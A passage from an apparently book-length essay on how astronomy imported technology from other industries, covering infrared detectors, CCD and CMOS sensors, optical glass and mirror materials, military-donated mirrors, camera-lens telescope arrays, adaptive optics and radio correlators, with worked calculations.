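Yet far-infrared detectors still improved. At the longest wavelengths, astronomers use bolometers, which absorb radiation and measure how much it warms them. Bradford and Zmuidzinas report in *The Future of Far-IR / Submillimeter Astrophysics with Single Dish Telescopes* that the mapping speed of bolometer arrays had roughly doubled every year for 20 years. Benford and colleagues call this trend "Richards law", by analogy with Moore's law for computer chips.

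| | Near-infrared arrays | Far-infrared bolometers |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for the basic technology | Mainly the military | Mainly science agencies |
| Time to double | 7 months | 12 months |
| Doublings in 20 years | 34 | 20 |
| Total gain in 20 years | 20 billion times | 1 million times |

The near-infrared came out ahead by a factor of about 20,000, but this comparison is too weak to show how much having a military customer helped.

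The near-infrared total depends heavily on the doubling time, which is rounded to seven months. If it were eight months, the gain over 20 years would be 1 billion-fold, and most of the lead would disappear. Squaring the sensitivity also inflates both totals, since a pixel that is 100 times more sensitive counts as a 10,000-fold gain, but the two fields use essentially the same measure.

The starting point matters even more. George Rieke's trend begins just before the first arrays, when astronomers still used single detectors. Going from one pixel to 1,024 of similar quality is ten doublings, and astronomers got them almost at once when they received a finished chip. Without that jump, the near-infrared improved by a factor of about 20 million, or one doubling every ten months, and its lead over the far-infrared falls from a factor of 20,000 to about 20. Far-infrared astronomers had to raise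 their pixel counts themselves, and after 20 years a typical bolometer array had no more than 400 pixels.

If this is right, the military customer mainly gave astronomers a head start. Growth after the first delivery was only somewhat faster than in the far-infrared.

Physical limits also leave some detectors more room to improve than others. The first near-infrared arrays had a readout noise of more than 1,000 electrons. By 2005 the industry had achieved most of the possible improvement, and the best laboratory arrays had a total noise of about 5 electrons. Bolometers on the ground had little room left to improve by 2004, because their noise was already as low as that from the sky and the warm telescope. Further progress had to come from adding pixels, which was difficult as long as each one needed its own wires. In space, where the background is far darker, bolometers could still improve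 by orders of magnitude.

Far-infrared astronomers also relied on technology from other industries. The germanium arrays on Spitzer used silicon readout circuits, and newer bolometers use superconducting thermometers patterned by lithography, the method chipmakers use to print circuits. Many outside customers paid for the tools used to make far-infrared detectors, although only astronomers paid for the detectors themselves. The far-infrared record therefore shows that a science can keep up exponential progress without an outside customer for the finished component, but it doesn't show what would have happened without a chip industry. Benford and colleagues were also asking NASA for more money, which gave them a reason to stress how little outside investment there had been.

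### When the supplier leaves

A component that scientists buy from a larger industry can disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with science. This happened first with photographic plates. Their use was declining by the 1980s, according to StarDate's *A New View* (2019), and Eastman Kodak, long the main maker of astronomical plates, eventually stopped producing them. Most observatories had switched to CCDs by then and were barely affected. Observers who photographed wide areas of sky had the most to lose, because a plate still covered far more sky than a chip did. Astronomers knew how to use plates, but Kodak had the skill to coat them evenly with a sensitive emulsion, so no observatory could have kept up the supply by itself.

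Texas Instruments, which had made the chips for Galileo and Hubble, left the business after an earthquake badly damaged its factory at Aizu-Wakamatsu in Japan in 2011. The company never restarted the CCD line. Infrared astronomers have lost suppliers too. When George Rieke thanked the array manufacturers for doing far more than astronomers could have expected, he mentioned that some of the groups had already disbanded; three American ones were left.

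None of these losses stopped astronomy, because by the time one supplier left there was another supplier or a better technology. Their effect is clearer in the price of detectors. In 1987 the largest scientific CCD, with 4 million pixels, cost over $80,000, while Japanese companies were selling video chips for about $200. In 2005, according to Holland, a scientific CCD with 8 million pixels still cost $50,000 to $80,000 or more, and only two to four companies sold them. The price per pixel had fallen by half to two-thirds in 18 years, a very slow decline for a silicon product. The technology had come from other industries, but there were too few scientists buying it to get mass-market prices.

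One answer is for scientists to make the component themselves. Holland's laboratory, Lawrence Berkeley in California, had a clean room where physicists made detectors for particle experiments out of thick, very pure silicon. In the 1990s they began making CCDs the same way. A thick chip absorbs deep red light that would pass through a thin one, so it detects very distant objects better. As of 2005, all of the laboratory's CCDs on ground-based telescopes had come from that room. For larger wafers, though, the laboratory went to a commercial chipmaker, DALSA.

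### CCDs and CMOS sensors in 2025 and 2026

The mass market has since moved from CCDs to CMOS sensors, which have an amplifier in every pixel and are made in ordinary chip factories. Because they don't pass charge across the whole chip, they avoid most of the weaknesses that PetaPixel lists for CCDs, including slow readout, high power use and poor manufacturing yield. According to Holland, a scientific CCD keeps its noise low by reading no more than 100,000 pixels a second through each amplifier. At that rate, one amplifier needs about 80 seconds to read 8 million pixels. CMOS sensors can read many pixels in parallel, so they suit subjects that change quickly. Although they are now standard in phones and cameras, Notebookcheck traces the modern version to work for space missions. Microscopists now use related sensors to count single electrons.

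By 2018 CMOS sensors brought in most of the revenue from visible-light sensors. Teledyne e2v, which makes both CMOS sensors and CCDs, acknowledges this in *CCDs will Continue to Provide a Crucial role* but argues that CCDs will remain the better choice for spectroscopy, medium to large telescopes and space science. The company has an obvious commercial interest in selling CCDs, but scientific CCDs already record nine out of ten photons at their best wavelengths, with noise of a few electrons, so a CMOS sensor can't beat them by much in a long exposure.

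The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025, has a camera with 189 imaging CCDs of about 16 million pixels each, for a total of 3.2 billion. That is 320,000 times as many as Fairchild's chip had in 1973. Larger chips account for a factor of about 1,700, and astronomers' practice of tiling chips side by side accounts for the remaining factor of 189. The chips' efficiency can hardly rise any further, so the main way left to make such a camera faster is to cover more area.

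This leaves astronomers using a technology that most other customers have abandoned. Teledyne still offers standard and custom CCDs, according to Teledyne Imaging's *CCDs For Space Imaging*. It also owns the former Rockwell business that makes near-infrared arrays, so much of the supply of both kinds of detector now depends on one corporate group. Astronomers can pay Teledyne to keep a specialised production line open, or they can switch to CMOS, as the mass market has, and adapt another component designed for phones.

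## Glass, mirrors and lenses made first for other customers

Telescopes gather light with lenses and mirrors, nearly all of which are made from glass. Astronomers have always bought far less glass than the people who wanted it for windows, wine glasses, lamps and casserole dishes. Hans Lippershey, the inventor of the telescope, made spectacle lenses for a living.

But glass from these trades was rarely good enough for a telescope, and several of the people who improved it were building instruments themselves. The case that outside industries drove the progress of instruments is therefore less clear for glass than for infrared detectors.

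### What a telescope needs from glass

Light travels more slowly in glass than in a vacuum. The refractive index, $n$, is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by its speed in the glass, so in glass with an index of 1.5 light moves at two-thirds of its vacuum speed. A converging lens is thickest in the middle, so it delays light most there, which bends the rays towards a focus.

Any streak with a slightly different index adds an unwanted delay. If the index is off by 0.00001 in one part of a lens 3 centimetres thick, the error in the light's path is 3 centimetres times 0.00001, or 300 nanometres. That is more than half a wavelength of green light and enough to spoil the image, yet nobody would notice such a streak in a window. Hartmann (2015), in *Optical glass*, lists the material defects that the international standard for optical drawings covers: internal stress, bubbles, inclusions,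 uneven index and *striae*, the glassmakers' word for streaks.

The designer also has to know the index, because the curves of the lens depend on it. The index is higher for blue light than for red, and glasses differ in how fast it changes with colour, a property called dispersion. Light never enters the glass of a mirror, so index and dispersion do not matter there, but the reflecting surface must keep its shape to within a fraction of a wavelength while the night air cools.

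Early astronomers could grind glass far better than glassmakers could melt it. *Optical glass and glass ceramic historical aspects and recent developments* (Hartmann, Jedamzik and Reichel, 2010) reports that measurements in 1992 showed lenses from Galileo's time had surfaces accurate enough for nearly perfect images in light of a single colour. In ordinary light, dispersion blurred the image, which polishing could not correct.

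### Why an achromatic lens needs two glasses

A simple lens brings blue light to a focus closer to the glass than red light. An achromatic lens brings the two together by combining a converging lens with a diverging one. The usual measure of a glass for this purpose is its Abbe number,

$$V = \frac{n-1}{n_{\text{blue}}-n_{\text{red}}}$$

where $n$ is the index for yellow light. A high Abbe number means low dispersion.

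Let $\phi$ be the power of a lens, which is one divided by its focal length. (In the instrument model the same letter stood for an elasticity.) For a thin lens the power equals $n-1$ times a number that depends only on the curves of its surfaces. Between red and blue the power therefore changes by $\phi/V$. When two thin lenses touch, their powers add up, and so do these changes. Red and blue come to the same focus if the changes cancel:

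$$\frac{\phi_1}{V_1}+\frac{\phi_2}{V_2}=0$$

If both lenses are made of the same glass, $V_1$ equals $V_2$ and the condition becomes $\phi_1+\phi_2=0$. The pair then has no focusing power, so an achromatic lens needs two glasses with different Abbe numbers.

If an optician pairs a crown glass with $V_1 = 60$ and a flint glass with $V_2 = 36$ to get a focal length of 1 metre, the total power is 1. The solution is $\phi_1 = 2.5$ and $\phi_2 = -1.5$, since these add to 1 and 2.5/60 equals 1.5/36. The optician therefore combines a converging crown lens of 40 centimetres focal length with a diverging flint lens of 67 centimetres. A single crown lens of the same total power would focus red and blue about 17 millimetres apart.

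The two glasses must also differ widely in dispersion. With Abbe numbers of 60 and 55, the powers would have to be 12 and −11, and lenses with such steep curves introduce other errors that are just as bad. A range of slightly different crown glasses is therefore of little help.

### From wine glasses to Fraunhofer's telescopes

Both glasses came from household trades. Crown glass was window glass, named for the way glassmakers spun it into a flat disc. Flint glass goes back to George Ravenscroft, who added lead oxide to his melts in the seventeenth century to make bowls, goblets and vases. Lead also gives glass a high dispersion, which did not matter to his customers.

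Some 70 years passed before Chester Moor Hall saw that the two glasses together could cancel the colour error, which suggests that the material alone was not enough. John Dollond later came to the same conclusion. The achromatic lens is one of the purest cases of imported technology in the history of instruments, because Hall and Dollond contributed the idea but both materials came from the glass trades.

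The imported glass was also poor. Flint glass was full of striae, which don't matter in a goblet but do in a lens. Hartmann and colleagues blame them for the slow progress of telescopes after Dollond. Pierre Louis Guinand solved the problem in 1805 by stirring the molten glass. Joseph Utzschneider, a Bavarian entrepreneur who ran an optical institute and wanted a reliable supply of good glass, hired him. In 1807 they began melting glass in a former monastery at Benediktbeuern, where Joseph Fraunhofer had joined them.

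Fraunhofer made glass for his own instruments. He studied how each ingredient changed the glass, and he was the first to measure the optical properties of his melts with physical methods. He needed fixed colours to measure against, and while looking for some he found the dark lines in the Sun's spectrum, which Kirchhoff, Bunsen and Huggins later built on. His glass research led to better telescopes, with good lenses 28 centimetres across, and to a new branch of science. This was a feedback loop, because the instrument maker himself produced the input that limited him most.

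This loop lasted about 20 years. After Fraunhofer died in 1826, the skill of melting optical glass gradually disappeared from Germany. Optical glassmaking depended on practised hands as well as recipes, so it could be cut off like a supply of goods.

In England, Michael Faraday showed the advantage of melting glass in platinum crucibles, and William Vernon Harcourt tried many newly discovered elements in his melts. Neither man's work led to a commercial glass. High taxes on melting glass, whether for optics, windows or bottles, discouraged further experiments.

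Guinand's family took the craft to Paris. In 1848 the head of their workshop, Georges Bontemps, moved to Chance Brothers near Birmingham, a large window-glass manufacturer that later glazed the Crystal Palace. For about 60 years the French company and Chance Brothers made most of the world's optical glass, and astronomers who wanted a large lens had few other suppliers.

### Jena, where instrument makers backed the research

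Towards the end of the nineteenth century, German instrument makers complained that the two foreign suppliers sent them only their worst batches of glass, if any. Carl Zeiss's workshop in Jena built microscopes by trial and error and could not predict how good each one would be. Zeiss asked the physicist Ernst Abbe for help, and Abbe found that the main obstacle was the lack of good glasses with sufficiently different dispersions. The achromatic condition shows why this mattered.

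Otto Schott, a chemist from a family of sheet-glass makers, made trial melts in his parents' house at his own expense and sent samples to Abbe. Abbe invited him to Jena, and in 1884 the three founded a glass laboratory with him. SCHOTT's *Our Corporate History* states that he developed optical glasses primarily for Zeiss's workshop. Schott could estimate a glass's properties from its recipe before melting it, and could repeat a melt reliably. Abbe measured the results and Zeiss tried them in instruments. *Optical glass* (Hartmann, 2012) dates the change from a craft product to a predictable material to roughly this period.

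At Jena, most of the pressure for better glass came from instrument makers, although Schott brought knowledge from his family's trade. The company's historians have a reason to emphasise Jena, and Hartmann and colleagues wrote as Schott employees. But it is hard to dispute that Zeiss needed better microscopes first and the new glasses followed. If the field is defined as astronomy alone, Jena glass is another advance that came from outside, because the founding customer made microscopes.

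Some of the technology then moved from optics to the general market. Schott's research produced a heat-resistant borosilicate glass, which contains boron oxide and expands little when heated. Before 1900, cities were using cylinders of this glass in gas street lamps.

Outside customers gained influence over optical glass in the twentieth century. The First World War cut France, Britain and the United States off from German supplies, and Chance Brothers had to increase its output as much as 18-fold very quickly. Bausch & Lomb began making optical glass in America, followed by Corning and others. In the 1930s George Morey discovered that glasses containing lanthanum combine a high refractive index with low dispersion. Eastman Kodak developed seven of these glasses, and designers now use such glasses in almost every kind of lens, including consumer camera lenses.

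Optical glasses can go off the market, as photographic plates did. Hartmann reports that almost 90 percent of glass types have disappeared from manufacturers' catalogues in recent decades, partly for environmental and economic reasons. In the 1990s, customers began asking for glass without lead or arsenic, and the Japanese company Hoya was the first to sell only such glass. Schott kept some lead glasses because they transmit near-ultraviolet light unusually well, and biologists who use fluorescence microscopes would have had no good replacement.

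### Silver, street lamps and the Palomar disc

The largest lens telescope with a single main lens is still the one at Yerkes Observatory, which opened in 1897 and has a lens 1.02 metres across. Engineers can hold a big lens only by its edge, so it sags under its own weight, and the glass has to be flawless all the way through. A mirror can rest on supports across its whole back, and bubbles inside it do little harm.

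For two centuries, telescope makers cast their mirrors from speculum metal, an alloy of copper and tin. It reflected only about two-thirds of the light and tarnished. Polishing the tarnish away could ruin the mirror's shape, and the optician then had to start again.

Chemical silvering solved this problem. In 1835 the German chemist Justus von Liebig noticed that a reaction could deposit a bright film of silver on glass. Makers of household mirrors could use it to replace their usual method, which exposed workers to mercury. Liebig improved the process in the 1850s after Carl August von Steinheil, an instrument maker, asked him for telescope mirrors. Steinheil and Léon Foucault in Paris soon built telescopes with silvered glass. When the silver tarnished, the owner could dissolve it and apply a new film without changing the shape of the glass. Silvering is hard to classify as either simply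 an import from another industry or an invention of astronomers, because household mirror makers were potential customers but a telescope maker pushed for the better version.

Silvering made glass the best material for large mirrors, but its main remaining weakness was that it expanded when heated. Corning Glass Works, in New York State, had developed low-expansion borosilicate glasses for railway signal lamps, because the hot glass in the lamps tended to crack when cold rain hit it. In 1915 it began selling a related glass as Pyrex cookware. George Ellery Hale, who had founded Yerkes, needed a mirror 200 inches (5 metres) across for a telescope on Palomar Mountain in California. General Electric first tried to make it from fused quartz, which expands even less, but failed after spending a great deal of money. Hale's team then turned to Corning's borosilicate glass.

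Corning cast the first disc in early 1934, but parts of the mould broke loose, floated up through the molten glass and spoiled it. Corning successfully cast a second disc that December and cooled it over about ten months to avoid locking in stress. The mould gave the disc a ribbed back, which made it much lighter and let air reach more of the glass, so its temperature evened out sooner.

To see what the choice of glass is worth, take a solid mirror 3.6 metres across and 60 centimetres thick. These are close to the dimensions of the main mirror at the Calar Alto observatory in Spain, for which Tech Briefs gives an expansion of 0.015 millionths per degree. Ordinary glass expands by about 9 millionths per degree and borosilicate glass by about 3.3. The change in diameter is the diameter times the expansion per degree times the change in temperature. For ordinary glass and a 10-degree change,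 that is

$$3.6\ \text{m}\times 9\times10^{-6}\times 10 = 324\ \text{micrometres}$$

A uniform change of this kind does little damage because the whole mirror grows in proportion and the observer can refocus. Uneven temperatures are more harmful because the warmer glass grows thicker and pushes the surface up. A common rule is that the surface can be off by at most about one-eighth of a wavelength, or 70 nanometres for green light.

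| | Ordinary glass | Borosilicate glass | Near-zero-expansion glass-ceramic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion per degree, in millionths | 9 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
| Growth in diameter over 10 degrees | 324 micrometres | 119 micrometres | 0.5 micrometres |
| Rise of the surface where the glass is 1 degree warmer | 5.4 micrometres | 2 micrometres | 0.009 micrometres |
| Temperature difference that uses up the 70-nanometre allowance | 0.013 degrees | 0.035 degrees | 8 degrees |

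When heated, borosilicate glass still expands more than a third as much as ordinary glass, so a solid mirror made of it would need an almost perfectly even temperature. This is why the ribs in the Palomar mirror mattered. Glass-ceramic expands only about 1/220 as much as borosilicate glass, which nearly removes the problem.

### Did Zerodur come from the kitchen?

The glass-ceramic at Calar Alto is Zerodur, which Schott makes. Popular accounts link it to the glass-ceramic tops of electric cookers but differ on which came first.

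Glass-ceramics began with an accident at Corning in the 1950s. S. Donald Stookey overheated a piece of light-sensitive glass, and it didn't sag or break as ordinary glass would have, because tiny crystals had grown in it. Manufacturers now grow these crystals on purpose by casting a glass and heating it on a careful schedule so that they form throughout. In a low-expansion glass-ceramic, the crystals shrink slightly as they warm while the glass between them expands, and with the right proportions the two effects nearly cancel.

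Accounts differ, even among Schott's own publications, on what the company first developed its glass-ceramics for. Savage, in *The Birth*, a trade-magazine article that draws on an interview with the head of Schott's Zerodur division, reports that the company started its research in the early 1960s with cookware in mind. According to a press release for the fiftieth anniversary of Schott's Ceran cooktop, the company originally made its glass-ceramics "primarily for applications in astronomy". Schott's *Exciting from start to future* gives a third version, in which the material first protected spacecraft from heat.

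In 1966 Hans Elsässer, director of the observatory in Heidelberg, asked Schott whether it could make a 4-metre mirror. West Germany's largest telescope was then a 1-metre instrument from 1910, and German astronomers feared for their standing. SPIE's *Low-expansion glass for telescopes* confirms that Schott had recently begun working with Stookey's new class of material, so the research was under way before any astronomer asked. Elsässer and his colleagues then specified near-zero expansion at room temperature and greater uniformity than cookware needs, and Jürgen Petzoldt tried many compositions to achieve this. Zerodur appeared in 1968, before Ceran cooktops, which Schott's *Innovation History* dates to 1971. Petzoldt later became one of the "fathers" of the cooktop, according to Schott.

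The general material probably came to Schott's laboratory through cookware, and the astronomers' order led Schott to develop it into Zerodur. The Max Planck Institute for Astronomy ordered 11 mirror blanks in November 1968, and about 150 specially trained workers took nearly nine years to deliver them. Some of what Petzoldt learned from the mirrors was probably then used in cooktops, since the two products share an inventor, but Schott was still working on the telescope order when the cooktops went on sale. The company's own timeline does not support the spacecraft story.

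Astronomers paid for Zerodur, but industry now uses more of it than they do. Savage reports that most of the demand comes from industrial equipment, including the machines that print circuits on silicon chips, and that almost every aircraft has some in its navigation system. A material specified for a mirror therefore helps to make the chips in astronomers' detectors and computers. The two-sector model requires this kind of return influence, but it is unlikely to be strong here because Zerodur is one component among thousands in a chip factory.

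Telescope builders also benefit from those other buyers, who help keep the production line open. Zerodur still has the composition Petzoldt chose, but Schott has learned to make larger and more uniform pieces, such as the four 8.2-metre mirrors of the Very Large Telescope in Chile.

### Mirrors from the armed forces

Astronomers sometimes got finished optics from military programmes for almost nothing. In 1969 the Pentagon no longer needed the mirrors it had bought for the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small space station from which astronauts were to spy on the Soviet Union. Benningfield explains in *Big Gifts* that robotic satellites had made the station obsolete.

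Corning had made six mirror blanks, each 1.8 metres across, for the US Air Force, but nobody had collected them. Aden Meinel, an astronomer who had kept up his contacts with the military, heard about the blanks and, according to Appenzeller, acquired them for a symbolic price. He mounted all six together and brought their light to a common focus in the Multiple Mirror Telescope in Arizona, which began work in 1979. Together the mirrors had the area of a single mirror about 4.4 metres across ($1.8\times\sqrt{6}$), which made the telescope the third-largest in the world at the time.

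The donated mirrors had shaped the telescope's odd design, which puzzled outsiders. According to Physics Today's *The Roman Space Telescope isn't the only US observatory* (2026), the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell understood it only after the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, declassified documents on where the mirrors had come from. Meinel's idea mattered more in the long run than the glass. The telescope depended on computers to keep its mirrors aligned, and it showed that astronomers could build a large aperture out of several smaller mirrors, as they did with some of the giant telescopes of the 1990s. In 1998 the observatory replaced the six military mirrors with a single large one.

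The builders of the Hubble Space Telescope saved NASA money by using mirror-making methods that military contractors had already developed. Much of the record is still secret, so the size of the saving is unclear. Hubble drew less on spy satellites than people often suppose, however. Dwayne Day, the historian of the KH-11 satellite mentioned earlier, told Physics Today that Hubble was not a direct copy of a reconnaissance satellite.

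Secrecy also stopped some transfers, because a spy agency, unlike an ordinary supplier, may not want more customers. In the 1960s the NRO offered NASA cameras from its Gambit satellites for photographing the Moon, and after a change of plan NASA wanted to point them at the Earth. The NRO feared that the pictures would reveal what its equipment could do, and NASA never used the cameras.

In 2011 the NRO offered NASA two unused spy telescopes stored in a warehouse in Rochester, New York. Their main mirrors were 2.4 metres across, the same size as Hubble's, but much lighter. The NRO has never named the programme behind them, but Day thinks the obvious candidate is the Future Imagery Architecture, which collapsed after its contractor ran late and over budget. NASA used one, without its classified equipment, as the basis of the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope.

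The gift encouraged NASA to plan a more capable and more expensive telescope than before, and the project took nearly 15 years and cost about $4.3 billion. Roman's view is about 100 times wider than Hubble's. Since the two mirrors are the same size, the extra width must come from the rest of the optical design and the camera. The military saved NASA from having to make a main mirror, but scientists and their contractors still had to build an observatory around it.

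The Roman Space Telescope launched on 30 August 2026 and sent back its first test image in September (Kovac, 2026, *NASA's Nancy Grace Roman Telescope glimpses its first cosmic light*). NASA released its first seven science views on 7 December. By then the telescope had reached its station about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. *NASA Rejoices in First Images from Roman Space Telescope* (Marcia Smith, 2026) reports that it is due to observe there for at least ten years. CBS News' *NASA unveils stunning "first light" images from the Roman Space Telescope* (2026) describes it as working almost flawlessly.

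### Telescopes made from camera lenses

According to El Dínamo's *Los mil ojos de MOTHRA, el telescopio que busca la columna vertebral* (2026), the astronomers Pieter van Dokkum and Roberto Abraham made a bet over beer more than a decade ago. Van Dokkum bet that a large number of Canon telephoto lenses could photograph some of the faintest objects in the sky, and he won.

The bet concerned things that are large and dim, such as the thin streams of stars around galaxies. *Ultra Low Surface Brightness Imaging with the Dragonfly Telephoto Array* (Abraham and van Dokkum, 2014) points out that telescopes had hardly improved at finding these in four decades. Over the same period, better detectors had let astronomers record small galaxies more than 100 times fainter than before. Stray light inside the telescope set the limit for large, dim objects, so sensitive detectors needed clean optics to be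 of use. Dust and roughness on a mirror scatter light, and the smaller mirror that hangs in front of the main one in most telescopes spreads it further, until the glow of bright stars covers the whole picture.

Telephoto lenses have no mirrors and nothing blocking their front. Manufacturers developed the fast ones for sports and wildlife photographers, who must freeze distant action in poor light and sometimes point the lens close to the Sun. But such a lens contains many pieces of glass (17 in this Canon model), and each surface reflects some light. From 2011 Canon sold this lens with a coating of microscopic cones spaced less than a wavelength of light apart. The cones make the change from air to glass gradual, so very little light bounces back. Researchers discovered the principle while studying why insect wings are so transparent, and it reached another science through a camera company.

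The first version described in 2014, called Dragonfly, had eight lenses, each 143 millimetres across. They all look at the same patch of sky, and software adds up their pictures. Because light-gathering area is proportional to the number of lenses, $N$, the array collects as much light as a single lens of diameter

$$143\ \text{mm}\times\sqrt{N}$$

Together, eight lenses are equivalent to a single lens 40 centimetres across. Their images contained about a tenth as much scattered light as images from well-shielded mirror telescopes, and in about ten hours they could record structures roughly six times dimmer than those telescopes usually reached.

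The cameras, their CCDs and the telescope mount were commercial products too, but the astronomers still had several problems to solve. Canon's mounting feet bent enough to ruin about 30 percent of the exposures until the team added rings to grip the front of each lens. The focus shifted when the air temperature changed by as little as one degree, so they wrote software to correct it through the night. They also pointed the lenses in slightly different directions so that a false reflection fell in a different place in each picture, which let them remove it.

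The buyer of a finished lens has to accept its design and may not be allowed to see it. The builders of CHIMERA, a fast camera on the 200-inch Palomar telescope, used a Canon lens and had to model it from a Japanese patent. *CHIMERA* (2016) reports that the lens gave sharp images but lost about 10 percent of the light in the centre of the field and 40 percent at the edge, probably because light entered it in a way Canon had not designed it for.

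Dragonfly later grew to 48 lenses, including 40 supplied by Canon, according to PetaPixel's *Researchers Bundle 24 400mm Lenses into Massive Telescope Array* (2021). Its successor, MOTHRA, is under construction in Chile. It will have 1,140 lenses on 30 mounts and gather as much light as a single lens 4.8 metres across, far larger than the Yerkes lens. In *Revealing a Hidden Universe*, MacDonald expected MOTHRA to be fully operational by the end of 2026. Alex Gerko, who founded an algorithmic trading firm, is paying for it.

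MOTHRA will have more than 140 times the light-collecting area of the eight-lens array without needing a better lens. Its builders are buying more lenses, and doubling the equivalent diameter takes four times as many. In the instrument model, this gain comes from importing more of a good whose quality stays the same. Adding lenses does not improve sharpness, because 1,140 small lenses resolve no finer detail than one.

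MOTHRA's main technical advance is its filters, which the builders developed for the project. Each lens has a filter that passes only a very narrow band of colour. Tilting the filter shifts the band, so astronomers can pick out the glow of hydrogen gas moving at different speeds. Using the unfinished array, van Dokkum, Abraham and colleagues found 22 curved shock fronts where clumps of gas from a dying star run into the thin gas around it (*Numerous bow shocks in the outer Helix Nebula*, 2026). The data were equivalent to about 20 minutes of observing with all 1,140 lenses.

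## Computing and automatic control in telescopes

MOTHRA's software only adds finished images together, but computers can also sharpen a telescope's images. In adaptive optics, a computer bends a mirror during the observation to cancel atmospheric blur. In a radio array, a computer combines the signals from separate antennas to produce images as sharp as those from a single dish as wide as the whole array.

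Both jobs take an enormous amount of arithmetic, and astronomers have mostly done it on chips that somebody developed for other customers.

### Correcting a mirror hundreds of times a second

Light from a star reaches the top of the atmosphere as a flat wave. Pockets of warmer and cooler air then delay parts of the wave by different amounts. For visible light, the wave stays roughly flat only over patches about 10 centimetres wide, and the pattern of delays changes within a few milliseconds (Davies and Kasper, 2012, *Adaptive Optics for Astronomy*). A long exposure through an 8-metre telescope is therefore about as blurred as one through a 10-centimetre telescope, although the larger telescope collects 6,400 times as much light.

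An adaptive optics system sends some of the light from a bright star to a wavefront sensor. The common type has a grid of tiny lenses, each of which makes a spot on a detector. Where the wave is tilted, the spot moves sideways. A computer turns these movements into voltages for small pistons, called actuators, behind a thin mirror. If one part of the wave lags by a micrometre, the actuator there pushes the mirror forward by half a micrometre, since the light covers that distance twice. The light reaches the sensor after reflecting off the mirror, so the sensor next measures whatever error remains, and the cycle repeats several hundred times a second.

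The computer's step is a single multiplication of a list by a table:

$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{s}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ lists the slopes the sensor measured and $\mathbf{v}$ lists the voltages. Astronomers work out the table $\mathbf{R}$ beforehand by recording how the spots move when they push each actuator. COME-ON, the first astronomical system, had 19 actuators and 20 small lenses. Each lens gives a horizontal and a vertical slope, so the table had 19 × 40 entries and each correction took 760 multiplications.

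To correct visible light on an 8-metre telescope, a system needs an actuator for every 10-centimetre patch, or roughly 5,000 in total. The table then has 5,000 × 10,000 entries. At 1,000 corrections a second, the computer has to perform 50 billion multiplications a second and finish each batch within about a millisecond. Such a system has about 260 times as many actuators as COME-ON and needs about 66,000 times as much computation per correction.

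Astronomers have partly got around this. The patches are larger in infrared light, so most systems on large telescopes use it and need only a few hundred actuators. Davies and Kasper also describe faster methods of calculation, including some in which the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of actuators. These methods reduce the need for computing power from outside astronomy by using better mathematics, which costs far less than a faster chip.

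With a deformable mirror, the Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona produced an image of a star with 85 percent of the peak brightness that a perfect telescope above the atmosphere would have given. The Arizona telescope also separated two stars 42 thousandths of an arcsecond apart, although the air typically blurs stars by about one arcsecond.

### An astronomer's idea and a secret programme

Horace Babcock, an astronomer at the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories, proposed the method in 1953. According to *Adaptive Optics for Extremely Large Telescopes* (2018), he planned to measure the wave with a rotating knife edge and correct it with an Eidophor mirror. The Eidophor projected television in cinemas, using an electron beam to shape a thin film of oil, so even the original plan relied on a part from another industry. Nobody could build the whole system at the time, and Davies and Kasper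 note that the technology took more than 30 years to mature.

The US military paid for much of the development in between. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted clear pictures of satellites from the ground, but the air blurs satellites just as it blurs stars. Their researchers ran the first experiments in the 1970s, and by 1982 the military had a working system on a 1.6-metre telescope on Maui, in Hawaii.

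Astronomers were also building their own adaptive optics systems. *Subaru Telescope* (2021), a history of the Japanese telescope in Hawaii, describes their work in the 1980s as independent of defence research. An attempt at the US national observatory failed, according to *Multiconjugate Adaptive Optics for Astronomy* (2020), but in 1989 a European team tested a system called COME-ON on a 1.5-metre telescope in France and got near-infrared images as sharp as the telescope's size allowed. The team did not obviously draw on the American programme, but it had some links to defence, since the "ON" in the name stands for ONERA, the French state aerospace laboratory, which belongs to the defence ministry.

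The military was ahead of astronomers on an important problem in adaptive optics, which needs a bright star very close to the target. Most targets don't have one, but a laser can make an artificial star by lighting up sodium atoms 90 to 100 kilometres above the ground. *Enabling Discoveries* (Kurczynski and Milojević, 2020), a history of an instrument programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), traces this idea to classified research that began in 1981. Two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, proposed it publicly in 1985 without knowing of the secret work. Wayne Van Citters, an NSF official who had been briefed on that work, argued that releasing the results would save astronomers years of effort and millions of dollars, and the government declassified much of the research in 1991.

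By then astronomers had a working system, a published proposal for laser stars and, at the University of Hawaii, a new kind of wavefront sensor, but no working laser star. Progress in astronomical adaptive optics sped up in the 1990s, and *Multiconjugate Adaptive Optics for Astronomy* places the change after declassification. Some of it would surely have happened anyway, because COME-ON had already shown that the method worked. Much work also remained, and the Keck Observatory in Hawaii, which has two 10-metre telescopes, first used a laser star in 2003, twelve years after declassification.

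Declassification probably saved astronomers time, but it did not give them the technique. The history of adaptive optics is nearly the reverse of the CCD's, because an astronomer had the idea and outsiders with more money built the hardware first. The main things missing in 1953 were fast electronics and sensitive detectors, which no observatory could have developed alone.

### Combining antennas by multiplication

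The finest detail a telescope can resolve depends on the wavelength divided by the telescope's width. Hydrogen gas in space emits radio waves 21 centimetres long, about 400,000 times the wavelength of visible light. A radio dish would have to be about 40 kilometres across to resolve as much detail at this wavelength as a 10-centimetre telescope does in visible light.

Radio astronomers use separate antennas spread over that distance instead. A *correlator* combines their signals. It first delays the signals so that waves from the same direction line up, and splits each signal into narrow frequency channels. It then multiplies the signals from two antennas together moment by moment and averages the products. The receivers' own noise is unrelated from one antenna to the next, so its products average out to zero, leaving the signal from the sky.

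Each pair of antennas in a radio interferometer measures how strongly the sky's brightness varies in stripes of a particular width and direction. The farther apart the antennas are, the finer the stripes they measure. With enough pairs, a computer can add up the stripes to make a picture, a method called aperture synthesis. Appenzeller traces the first radio interferometers to military work in the Second World War. He says the Very Large Array in New Mexico, completed in 1980, was the first to routinely produce complete, detailed radio images of complicated objects.

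With $N$ antennas, each one forms a pair with $N-1$ others. Counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

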